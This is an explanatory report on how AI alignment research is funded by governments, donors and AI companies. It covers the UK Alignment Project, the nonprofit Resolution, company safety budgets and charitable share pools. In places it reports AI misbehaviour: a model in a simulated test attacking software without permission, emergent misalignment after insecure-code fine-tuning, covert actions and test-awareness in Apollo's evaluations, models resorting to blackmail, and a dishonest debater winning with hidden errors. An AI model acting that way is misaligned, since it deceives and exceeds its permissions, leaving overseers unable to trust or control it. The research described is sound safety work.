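The Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with over £15 million. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the project would offer grants, up to £5 million of cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, and private investment for startups working on alignment.

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, staff shortlisted 101 of them and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. In February 2026, 60 projects won funding, about 7% of all applications and 59% of those shortlisted. The fund had grown to £27 million by then, or about £450,000 per project.

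Many of the winners work in subjects other than AI. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying, among other things, what an AI system should remember and forget. Designers can shape a machine's behaviour by making it forget something, which nobody can do with people.

At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a new way to train models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model makes few errors. Many different settings of those numbers achieve this, and it is hard to predict which one the usual methods will produce. The Stanford method should produce settings that follow a known probability distribution. If it works at a useful scale, researchers might be able to steer training away from misaligned models.

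*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects. In one, Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is working on failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a model misbehaves once in a million requests, 10,000 test requests have only a 1% chance of catching it. Statisticians have tools for rare events, but AI evaluators seldom use them.

Companies have little commercial reason to pay for most of this, so the fund did reach neglected work. The field is also small enough that a member of the fund's advisory board, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded one of the nonprofits it supports. That nonprofit, LawZero, received a grant for an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them in language that people can follow.

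### Who put in what

The fund lists 16 backers, but only a few of their contributions are easy to find:

| Backer | Contribution |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6M |
| Amazon Web Services | Up to £5M in cloud credits |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation | C$1M (about £0.5M), for the Canadian projects |
| British and Australian public bodies, Microsoft, Anthropic, and six donors and investors | About £16M between them |

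The last row is correct only if the £27 million includes all of Amazon's credits. In that case, OpenAI and Amazon supplied 39% of the fund, and governments supplied less than about 61%, since Microsoft, Anthropic and the donors also contributed.

About £12 million of the total arrived after the launch, nearly half of it from OpenAI. The original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects at £450,000 each, so the later money made room for another 27. OpenAI explained that the institute already had a selection process and a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals. OpenAI did not need to set up its own programme because the institute had already sorted through 800 applications. This is the fixed-cost form of crowding in, where one funder pays to find good projects and others can then support them without paying for their own search.

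It is less clear how much of the money was new to alignment. Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund already supported the field and might otherwise have spent their shares on other alignment projects. OpenAI had already run a round of grants for outside researchers and might have run another. Canada's contribution came from an existing safety research programme, which would probably have spent it on AI safety in Canada anyway, though perhaps not on alignment. The money from Amazon and Microsoft is more likely to be new, because neither company regularly donates to the field.

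If half of the £12 million would otherwise have gone elsewhere, public leadership added £6 million of alignment research, or about 13 projects. That is a good return on work the institute had to do anyway.

Company funding has a drawback because the institute also tests its backers' models. Perhaps two-fifths of the fund's money comes from two companies, and the fund would shrink a great deal if they withdrew. That gives its managers a reason to stay on good terms with them, even though the companies' money goes to researchers rather than to the institute's own budget and OpenAI has no say in choosing projects.

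### From the institute to Resolution

Geoffrey Irving worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became the institute's chief scientist. In June 2026 he announced a new nonprofit, first called Sequent, with two members of the institute's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau. The other four founders came from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. One of them, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in mathematics to work there. More researchers from both groups joined the founders.

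AI companies mostly do alignment research by experimenting on the models they have. Irving worries that methods tuned on those models may fail on much more capable ones, when people can no longer check the results. Resolution wants theory that explains in advance when a method will work. It hopes to prove that a training method would be safe under simplified assumptions, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible, though it doesn't expect to prove that a real neural network is safe.

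One method it wants to understand is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that the truth will be easier to defend. When Irving was at OpenAI, he hired Beth Barnes, who tested the idea with people. Her debaters argued about the answers to physics problems that the judge had not seen. Barnes fixed several flaws in the rules but could not stop a dishonest debater from winning with a long, complicated argument that contained a mistake neither side could locate. The honest debater could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, which gave the judge little reason to agree. Irving told the podcast 80,000 Hours that nobody has a good solution, and that other methods in which AI systems help supervise one another could fail in the same way.

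Theoretical research has traditionally needed little money beyond salaries. Resolution needs much more because it plans to automate a large part of the work. A computer can check a formal proof, so AI agents searching for proofs get a clear signal of success, much as Wen and colleagues' agents got a score. The founders also expect theory to help them choose which automated experiments to run. They plan to buy a lot of access to AI models and enough chips for small and medium experiments, but they don't plan to do large training runs.

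Someone still has to decide what to prove, because an agent could produce a correct proof about a bad definition of safety, and a proof checker would accept it. Irving co-wrote a paper titled *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, and Resolution's founders are not confident that automation will work in time. They count evidence that alignment is harder than people hope as a useful result.

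### What $160 million buys

Resolution will receive a base of $108 million, which includes a small budget for grants to other groups. Another $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much compute it needs. Coefficient Giving took six weeks to go from a first conversation to a confirmed grant, while the Alignment Project took nearly seven months to go from launch to its first awards. The comparison somewhat favors Coefficient Giving, since it had one group with a well-known leader to assess and the institute had more than 800 applications.

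The founders hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, and at least ten times as much later if the work went well. They planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Hiring seems to be going faster than that, since a job listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* describes a plan for more than 60 staff in six months.

How long the money lasts depends mainly on compute. Suppose each employee costs $400,000 a year, including taxes and benefits:

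| Staff | Compute spending | Total per year | Base grant lasts | Full grant lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Half of payroll | $36M | 3 years | 4.4 years |
| 60 | Equal to payroll | $48M | 2.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 80 | Twice payroll | $96M | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The cost per person is a guess, but the pattern holds for any plausible figure. An organisation that succeeds in automating its research will want to spend more on compute, so it would need another large donor sooner.

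The extra $52 million is conditional on Resolution's growth. That is sensible if the main doubt is whether Resolution can find enough good people, and the money remains available for other uses if it can't. But the condition also gives Resolution a reason to hire people it would otherwise have turned down. Tying the money to research results would have had a different problem, because the grant is partly meant to find out whether the research is possible.

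### Independent of whom?

Joining an AI company would have given the founders access to its models and a view of how it trains them. One of their two reasons for staying outside was that they might have to raise the alarm if they find only obstacles to alignment: "We might need to yell". Irving has since said he would rather publish obstacles continually than save them for one dramatic warning.

Their other reason is that safety research at companies has narrowed to a few approaches, nearly all experimental. A theorist who joins a company to do something different may soon be helping with an urgent problem in the next model. Delaney and colleagues' count of company papers gives some support for this narrowing, since only 3% were on safety by design. Irving thinks companies neglect theory mainly out of habit, because they have learned from decades of machine learning that experiments work.

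One organisation with many approaches could narrow in the same way, so Resolution plans to give each research director much freedom over hiring, culture and research direction. The founders still want the teams close together because a partial success in one area can fill a gap in another. For example, a proof might show that debate has a safe outcome in principle, while research on how networks learn might show that training would never reach it. If very capable AI arrives in a few years, separate groups that share findings every six months would have time for only a few such exchanges beforehand.

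Resolution's independence is limited because it will need the companies' newest models to automate research. It expects some of these models to be available only to organisations with strong security. The founders favour a large organisation partly because it can spread the cost of security over many projects. But a company can refuse access even to a secure organisation, and it may be less willing to help one that publicly calls its methods unsafe. Staff at the AI Security Institute, by contrast, can use several frontier models before their release.

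Resolution also depends entirely on Coefficient Giving for now. It wants other funders once it has shown some success, and hopes the OpenAI Foundation and donors with Anthropic shares will make that easier. A team inside government also has only one main funder. A government is just as likely to lose interest as the couple who fund Coefficient Giving, but much less likely to run out of money.

### Did donors drain a public body?

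The AI Security Institute already pays well above ordinary civil service rates. Its *Expression of Interest* for the Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems, gives a range of £65,000 to £145,000. The top figure combines a basic salary of £74,605 with a technical allowance of £70,395. But £145,000 is about $194,000, less than the $198,000 Resolution has advertised for an operations job in Berkeley. Resolution's senior researchers presumably earn a good deal more than that. The institute's pension contribution, worth up to £21,600 a year, makes up some of the difference. Resolution describes its pay as well above what nonprofits and universities offer, though it can't match the shares that frontier companies give their staff.

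Irving told 80,000 Hours that he left for family reasons, because it was better for his partner to return to the United States, so pay does not seem to explain his departure. He also spoke warmly of the institute, which he had found less bureaucratic than DeepMind when he joined. He thinks he can do his work only in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, so he would probably have left the government whatever Coefficient Giving did.

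That explains less about why his colleagues left, since Resolution lets some researchers work from London and they could leave the institute without moving house. The organisation must have offered them something the government didn't, whether money, compute, the research plan or the chance to keep working with Irving. The announcement came a month before the grant, which suggests that a signed offer from a donor did not prompt the move. But they may well have expected an offer, given how fast donations were growing.

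The institute will find senior researchers hard to replace because, according to Irving, it attracts very strong junior staff much more easily. Resolution wants senior researchers and does not currently plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring. If this continued, the institute would train researchers and donor-funded laboratories would hire them once they could work alone. Universities have long trained researchers for industry in this way, but they have a steady supply of professors to do the training.

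Resolution's founders acknowledged this risk, writing that a shortage of experienced people to help found organisations already limits how much money the field can spend, and that "We may contribute to this shortage". They also thought they might reduce opportunities for younger researchers. To compensate, they proposed publishing openly, sharing their tools, supporting smaller groups' funding requests and possibly making grants. None of these steps would replace a mentor, though they would help other groups get more out of the people they have.

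The size of the loss depends on where Resolution's staff come from. If it hired 15 people from the institute and Timaeus, 25 from other alignment groups and 20 from mathematics, physics and the rest of computer science, the field would gain only 20 of those 60 people until the groups they left filled their vacancies. Irving wants to attract strong researchers from other subjects, so the gain could be larger. A donor could ask each new employee for their last job, which would be a better measure of what the grant added than the number of staff.

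However, donors have funded the research on a scale that the institute had not. The base grant alone is worth about three times the whole Alignment Project. No civil service pay scale would have allowed the salaries, and a minister would have struggled to defend promising such a sum to seven founders after six weeks. By contrast, the AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes one of its ordinary programmes, a Challenge Fund that opened in 2025, paid at most £200,000 per project and normally took 10 to 12 weeks from application to the start of work. The fund paid monthly in arrears, after researchers had reported on their progress, which protects taxpayers but means that a small nonprofit has to find the first month's salaries elsewhere.

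However, Resolution differs from the old team in more than size. Irving described the institute's alignment team as a bet on building a field, and Resolution as a bet on machines. The move seems to have left behind the work of choosing and supporting 60 outside projects. In February, the institute said that applications for another round would open in the summer. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and gives no reason for the change, though the institute expects to run other academic grant programmes. An obvious reason is that the people who ran the fund left, but the government may also have had other uses for the money.

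The complaint that donors drained a public body is fair about the grant programme but much weaker about the research. The damage to the programme would also have been cheap to prevent. Coefficient Giving is not among the Alignment Project's listed backers, yet it could fund a repeat of the whole first round for about $36 million, less than a quarter of what it promised Resolution. A second round would still need people to review applications, but the institute did that once with help from outside experts, and the first round left 41 shortlisted proposals unfunded.

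### What is left of the institute's alignment work

The AI Security Institute still had an alignment team in October 2026. It was recruiting someone to lead the team's work on risks from AI agents, and was inviting interest from possible research directors. The institute's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations* describes the work on agents as setting out, with national security officials, how agents could cause serious harm and finding practical defences. The institute was already recruiting for this work before the departures, so it is not a replacement for Irving's. It is hard to tell from outside how many of the original team remain.

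The AI Security Institute's Red Team has a separate alignment group. It tests models before and after release for deception, sabotage of research and attempts to copy themselves out of a company's computers. It also advises the companies on training and monitoring. In September the institute published a Red Team evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in a simulation, without permission attacked software that other programs rely on. Companies have little reason to look for findings like this, and a government is well placed to publish them.

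The institute therefore seems to have kept its ability to detect misalignment, while much of its theoretical work on preventing it has moved to Resolution. That division may be reasonable, because testing benefits from early access to models and from staff who can discuss secret information with intelligence agencies, and a nonprofit would struggle to get either. Irving added that some governments listen only to other governments, and that they took far more notice of evidence from outside groups such as METR when the institute presented it alongside its own.

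He also argued that many safety researchers at companies should move to governments or nonprofits, because the companies already have so many that one more adds less. By that reasoning, a donor does more good by hiring a researcher away from a frontier company than by hiring the same researcher away from a government.

### Public money elsewhere

Other governments have spent little on alignment research as such. The amounts below come from different years, and several pay for neighbouring work:

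| Programme | Amount | In dollars | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Alignment Project, first round | £27M | $36M | Includes company and donor money |
| Britain's ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59M | $79M | Spread over several years |
| US National Science Foundation, from 2023 | $20M | $20M | Open Philanthropy paid part of it |
| US AI institute at the federal standards body, 2024 | Up to $10M | $10M | Mostly testing and standards |
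| European Commission testing contracts, 2025 | €9M | about $10M | Help with enforcing the EU's AI law |

Together these come to about $155 million, slightly less than Coefficient Giving's one grant to Resolution. The total excludes university grants that happen to support alignment and the budgets of government institutes such as Britain's, which has recruited over 100 technical staff. Public spending is therefore higher than the table shows, but no government outside Britain appears to run a large programme for alignment itself.

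ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is the largest entry. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams in abstract mathematics and in formal verification (proving that software does what its designers specified). Resolution wants to do similar work. Britain set ARIA up to back research that might well fail, so a few disappointing results should not end the programme.

Canada spends little on its four projects in the Alignment Project. Each gets C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The first year costs C$660,000 in total, so the C$1 million that CIFAR has committed would not cover a full second year for all four. A professor can hire a research assistant on those terms but can hardly promise to support a doctoral student.

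American funding carries the most obvious political risk. The White House proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's 2026 budget by more than half. Congress rejected most of the cut, but a researcher choosing a subject for the next five years can't count on that happening every time. The AI institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology has already dropped "safety" from its name, and even if it keeps its whole budget, it could turn from alignment to commercial standards or competition with China.

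European money may be steadier because it is tied to a legal duty. The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to supervise the most capable models, and it can't do so without paying people who know how to test them. But this duty also favours spending on checks of existing models, so researchers studying how to align the models of five years from now are unlikely to win enforcement contracts.

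British ministers have defended alignment research as a way to get people to use AI. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust one of the biggest barriers to adoption and said alignment research addresses it. This gives the government a reason to pay even if it doubts that AI could be catastrophic. That justification could become awkward if the research found that the newest models were too dangerous to use. Irving now thinks AI development should already have slowed down, and he can say so more freely from Berkeley than he could as a government scientist.

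## Alignment research inside AI companies

Geoffrey Irving argues that one more safety researcher adds less at an AI company than elsewhere, and the same could be true of money. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together probably spend $1 billion to $4 billion a year on safety research, while donors are likely to give $540 million to $800 million to technical work in 2026. If the companies are already paying for the research, alignment may not need donations.

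### Estimating what they spend

Any estimate of company spending has to start from staff numbers, accounts and a few public statements.

By a narrow count, about 40 people worked on technical safety at Anthropic in 2025, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Parmy Olson's much broader count in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) found roughly 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI, or 3.4%, according to *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. Olson doesn't seem to have defined a safety job, so the 373 may include people who work on policy or on blocking abusive users.

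Anthropic's staff cost more than $100,000 per person per month, or at least $1.2 million a year, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). The estimate below uses this company-wide average for Anthropic and an assumed $600,000 to $1.2 million per person per year for the other two companies.

Compute costs a lot more than staff. For Anthropic, the calculation is

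safety compute = compute spending × share used for research × share of research used for safety

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If it spends about the same in the fourth quarter, the total for the year will be about $29 billion.

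The share used for research is less certain. Gan's 73% also counts free users, so the estimate uses a range of 40% to 73%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives Anthropic's own figure for the safety share, which covers July 13–20. Research carried out by AI systems used about 12% that week. Multiplying the year's compute spending by the research and safety shares gives $0.7 billion to $1.3 billion. The $1.7 billion to $2.5 billion implied by Anthropic's third-quarter costs is higher because it includes staff and the company spent much less earlier in the year.

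OpenAI's research compute cost roughly $8.5 billion in 2025. Josh You finds that its compute spending has been tripling each year, which would make the 2026 figure about $25 billion. OpenAI doesn't publish what share of its compute goes to safety, so the estimate uses a range of 1% to 6%. The bottom of the range is the low end of what one of OpenAI's former teams reportedly received, and the top is Anthropic's figure. Even less information is available for Google DeepMind, so the table simply assumes that compute costs between one and five times as much as staff.

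| Company | Safety staff | Staff cost | Compute cost | Total for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40–140 | $0.05–0.17B | $0.7–1.3B | $0.7–1.4B |
| OpenAI | 15–200 | $0.01–0.24B | $0.3–1.5B | $0.3–1.8B |
| Google DeepMind | 30–130 | $0.02–0.16B | $0.02–0.8B | $0.04–0.9B |
| **All three** | **85–370** | **$0.1–0.4B** | **$1.0–3.6B** | **$1–4B** |

(Anthropic and Google DeepMind can't both be at the top of their staff ranges, since they share about 170 people.)

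At Anthropic and OpenAI, safety would therefore use about 3% to 6% of research compute. The estimate would change most if Anthropic's week in July was unusual. "Safety" also includes work other than alignment. If only a third of the low total is alignment research, the three companies spend about $350 million on it, which is less than donors give to technical work. If all of the high total is alignment research, they spend at least five times as much as donors. The companies most likely spend more than donors, but the evidence for that is one company's figure for one week.

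Publication counts are a poor measure of how much alignment research companies do. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, by Lennart Finke, used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title. It found that safety's share of publications was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. But readers pointed out that Finke had missed a separate site where Anthropic publishes many alignment posts, and that companies seldom publish the research that makes their best models more capable. A company can also raise its safety share by publishing less of its other work.

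### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. The company promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The commitment was unusually specific for a company's alignment work, and it failed within a year.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, who said the team never got close to 20%. The team had an ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but managers routinely refused. A later New Yorker investigation, as summarized by Tech Brew, put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

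The promise was also badly worded. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last year. And because it covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, its value would shrink as the company grew. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and tripled its supply every year after that:

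| Year of the promise | OpenAI's compute | Share if the team gets 5 units a year | Share if it gets 20 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 300 | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.2% | 0.7% |

Even on the generous reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise in full by giving the team 2% of its compute over the four years. On the other reading, 0.5% would have been enough. The reported 1% to 2% is still a clear shortfall because it covers the first year, when the promise was worth the most.

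In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weak model supervised a stronger one, the set-up that Anthropic's automated researchers later worked on. But Kahn's sources said a lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Most thought the problems got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever stopped working at the company, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the problems had been there from the start.

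Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had struggled to get compute. OpenAI disbanded the team, reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members, and merged their work into its other research (Goldman, 2024). A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the safety of very advanced AI had left by August.

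Some of that expertise stayed in the field, since Leike went to Anthropic to lead alignment research. A separate team may also have been a mistake in the first place. Holmes argued in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* for spreading safety researchers through the company, while agreeing that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who sit with the people training a model can influence it sooner. But once their budget is part of a larger one, it is much harder to see if it shrinks.

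OpenAI says it has kept its 2023 pledge. In the summer of 2024 it told US senators that the 20% was for safety work across the whole company, which would let it count work such as testing a product before release. Almost everybody had understood the 20% to be for the Superalignment team, and OpenAI has not published the numbers needed to check whether it met either version.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said after the resignations that they wanted more testing of models in development and less theory about future ones. The company's recent spending fits that. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026 and said new safety monitoring was adding about 20% to its compute use. If that overhead applied to only a fifth of a $25 billion research bill, it would still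 cost $1 billion a year. So OpenAI will now pay a lot for safety when a model it already has causes problems. Monitoring catches bad behaviour, but somebody still has to work out why models behave badly and how to train ones that don't.

A better promise would specify which team gets the compute, in what units, by what date and who will check. Anthropic has gone part of the way towards this. It says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will take in evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and let them monitor figures such as how it allocates compute. That would make a cut visible, but Anthropic has not promised a minimum. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, must balance shareholders' financial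 interests against those of the people it affects and its public purpose, which leaves its directors a great deal of discretion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company plays down to investors how much it would pay for safety, and notes that it does not intend to slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

### What companies are good at, and what they avoid

If Anthropic has 140 safety staff, the estimate above works out to at least $5 million of compute per person a year. A fellow in its training programme gets about $180,000 of compute, annualised. Some experiments are possible only with the larger amount.

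Besides money, companies can offer alignment researchers better access to models. Outside researchers usually see a finished model, while a company's researchers can compare versions from different stages of training, change one part of the training process and train again. If a model starts to deceive its users halfway through training, they have some chance of finding out what caused it. They can also study a model months before its release and put a fix straight into the product.

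Alignment researchers at AI companies work for an employer that may not like what they find. Until 2024, departing OpenAI staff had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said that he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that it was changing the paperwork. Finke writes that safety researchers he knows at Google DeepMind seem to find it harder than others to get resources or permission to publish. His account is second-hand, and companies do sometimes publish embarrassing results. For example, Anthropic's work on models that resort to blackmail included its own models. But outsiders have no way of knowing what companies leave unpublished.

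Companies also have little reason to adopt a method that loses them customers. Gan compares taking extra safety compute from capability research with taking it from customers. In the baseline, a company that takes it from customers, mostly early on, ends up within one percentage point of the lowest chance of catastrophe under any tested rule, including rules that also cut capability research. The company could therefore get nearly all of the benefit without falling behind in research, but it would have to turn away paying customers, whom a competitor would gladly serve.

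Studying a rival's model is also awkward, because the rival has no duty to help and people will suspect the motives behind any criticism. Anthropic and OpenAI did it in the summer of 2025, when each ran its alignment tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. The exchange was voluntary, and either company can decline to repeat it. An independent laboratory is a more natural place for this work because it wouldn't look like a competitor.

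### What outsiders get from companies

Companies support outside researchers with money, credits and access. These are some of the programmes:

| Programme | Amount | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fellowship | About $125,000 per fellow for four months, half of it compute | Anthropic staff act as mentors |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, 2023–24 | $10M in all, in grants of $100,000 to $2M | One round, for universities, nonprofits and individuals; Eric Schmidt was a partner |
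| AI Safety Fund, from 2023 | Over $10M at launch | Mainly for evaluating dangerous capabilities |
| Thinking Machines Lab's safety grants, 2026 | Up to $50,000 each, in credits | For safety research on models that anyone can download |
| OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 each, in credits | Credits last a year |

The AI Safety Fund belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. Philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn, put money into it alongside the companies. The fund is useful to people who build tests, but it was never meant to pay for alignment research in general, and at $10 million it is about the size of one large grant from Coefficient Giving.

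Anthropic's fellowship has probably cost about $25 million, assuming all of its 200 or more fellows cost as much as current ones. Including the two $10 million funds and OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, the companies have spent roughly $50 million on outsiders since 2023, though some of that money came from donors. That is about 5% of the low estimate of what the three companies spend on safety in one year. The total leaves out smaller programmes and credits, but these would have to be enormous to change the comparison much.

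Anthropic does not seem to plan a big change. In October 2026 it told Axios that its safety and interpretability research would continue inside the company and its new charitable fund would make other kinds of giving possible (Bradley Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*).

Companies can give credits cheaply because spare capacity costs them less than they charge for it, but the credits can still be worth a lot to a small group. The maximum award in Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) would cover one researcher's compute for more than three months at the rate Anthropic gives its fellows. Thinking Machines suggests projects such as studying when training on narrow, harmful examples changes a model's behaviour more widely, or whether safeguards survive further training. Because anyone can download the weights of these models, researchers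 can look inside them and keep a copy that nobody can take away if the results are unwelcome.

A company that controls access to a closed model can suspend an account for breaking its misuse rules, even if the user was trying to test the safeguards. Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter in 2024 asking companies to protect good-faith testing from such suspensions. A laboratory that depends on free credits or early access has to consider its relationship with the company before it publishes, much as grantees do with Coefficient Giving. Credits also don't pay salaries, so the researchers who use them need support from a donor or a university.

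### Could donors leave it to the companies?

There is a good case that AI companies could sustain alignment research themselves. They have the models, most of the compute and many of the best people, and they can apply results immediately. They also have a growing reason to want alignment to work, because people who put up with a chatbot that occasionally lies won't give an agent that does so access to their email and bank account. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its share sale, according to Mowshowitz, so it could easily afford to double its safety research. Automating the research favours companies further, because they own the best models and can run them at cost. On this view, another $100 million from donors would add only 2.5% to 10% to what the three companies already spend, and it would fund people with worse tools.

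Much of this seems right for work that companies already do well. It is a weaker argument against all outside research, because some of the most useful findings of the past two years started outside companies.

In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, several of them at a tiny nonprofit called Truthful AI, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users code with security holes and not mentioning them. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and some of those answers said AI should enslave humans. This effect became known as emergent misalignment. It disappeared when the training examples made clear that the user wanted insecure code for a class, so the original examples seemed to have taught the model something about what sort of character it was meant to be.

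The researchers needed only the customisation service that OpenAI sells. OpenAI then studied the question with tools the outside researchers lacked. Its staff found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that corresponded to a misaligned character, and showed that training on a few hundred good examples could undo most of the damage. The outside researchers had noticed an effect that nobody at the companies had reported, but OpenAI was much better placed to explain it. This looks like crowding in, with outside work prompting research at the company, though OpenAI might have found the effect itself a year later.

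Apollo Research, a nonprofit at the time, worked more closely with OpenAI in 2025. Apollo designed tests for covert behaviour, such as a model secretly withholding information or breaking a rule. OpenAI trained its o3 model to read and reason about a set of principles against such behaviour before acting. The rate of covert actions in the tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the researchers found that this was partly because the model had become more likely to recognise that it was being tested. A company working alone might have been tempted to report only the drop.

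These examples were chosen in hindsight because they succeeded. For every Truthful AI there may be twenty small groups whose work nobody used, and no one has compared what a dollar achieves inside and outside a company. Apollo's study also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Still, the examples show that a few people with modest budgets can change what the companies work on, which would be surprising if company research covered everything important.

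Company spending could also fall quickly, through a single budget decision. If Anthropic cut safety's share of its research compute from 6% to 4%, the reduction would be worth between $230 million and $420 million a year, or about half of what donors are likely to give to technical work in 2026. Donors could not make up the difference. Until outside evaluators are in place and free to publish the figures, people outside the company might not know about such a cut.

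## Anthropic and OpenAI shares as a source of funding

Some potential donors to alignment research are much richer than the current ones. Anthropic, its staff, its cofounders and the nonprofit that controls OpenAI have promised or set aside shares worth about $415 billion for charitable purposes. Five percent of that is about $21 billion, 14 times the cautious estimate of what donors will commit to AI safety in 2026. But many of the owners cannot sell their shares yet, and most have said little about alignment.

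### Four pools of shares

Anthropic joined the stock market in November 2026 at $83 a share. The table uses that price for Anthropic and the end of 2025 for OpenAI:

| Pool | Value | Legal force | Who decides on gifts | When large gifts can start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70B | Anthropic has moved the shares into a subsidiary | Anthropic's board | No date announced |
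| Employees' pledged shares and the company's match | $66B | Written terms for the match | Each employee | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Cofounders' pledges | $112B | None | The seven cofounders | Between about May and November 2027 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167B | A nonprofit owns the shares | The foundation's board | Already under way |

Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund in October and gave it 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. According to the stock market filing quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), Anthropic's board will decide what the fund gives away until the board approves a governance structure. The fund may also sell its shares. This commitment is firmer than a statement of intent because the company has set the shares aside, but no independent charity owns them yet.

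The board may add up to another 2% of the company to the fund each time the share price rises 50% above the last milestone, starting from $83. The price has to close above the new milestone on at least 90 of 120 trading days. If the board added the full 2% at the first new milestone, $124.50, the 50% rise in the share price would more than double the fund's value, to about $148 billion.

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation programme. For each share they pledge, the company adds three for longer-serving employees and one for newer ones, so a gift of $100,000 can become $400,000. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that, at $95 a share, employees have pledged $23 billion and the company will add another $53 billion. At $83 a share, the total is $66 billion. Matching already cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025, well before the company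 listed.

Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged to donate 80% of their shares. The company's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the cofounders have not decided when they will give or to whom. Transformer valued the pledges at $37.8 billion in early 2026. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, put them at $79 billion in October, and a month later they were worth $112 billion at the offer price.

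The cofounders can fulfill their pledges to donate without giving up control. Through a jointly owned company, they hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and each keeps a say in how to use those votes after giving away as much as 98% of their shares. This removes one common reason for founders to delay giving. Charities will have little influence as shareholders, because the shares in the fund and the match carry no votes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also votes the Anthropic shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

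The OpenAI Foundation has the firmest claim to its shares. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) lists the foundation's holding as $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares. This makes the foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets. Bradley Olson reports that it owns 26% of OpenAI and can appoint the company's board.

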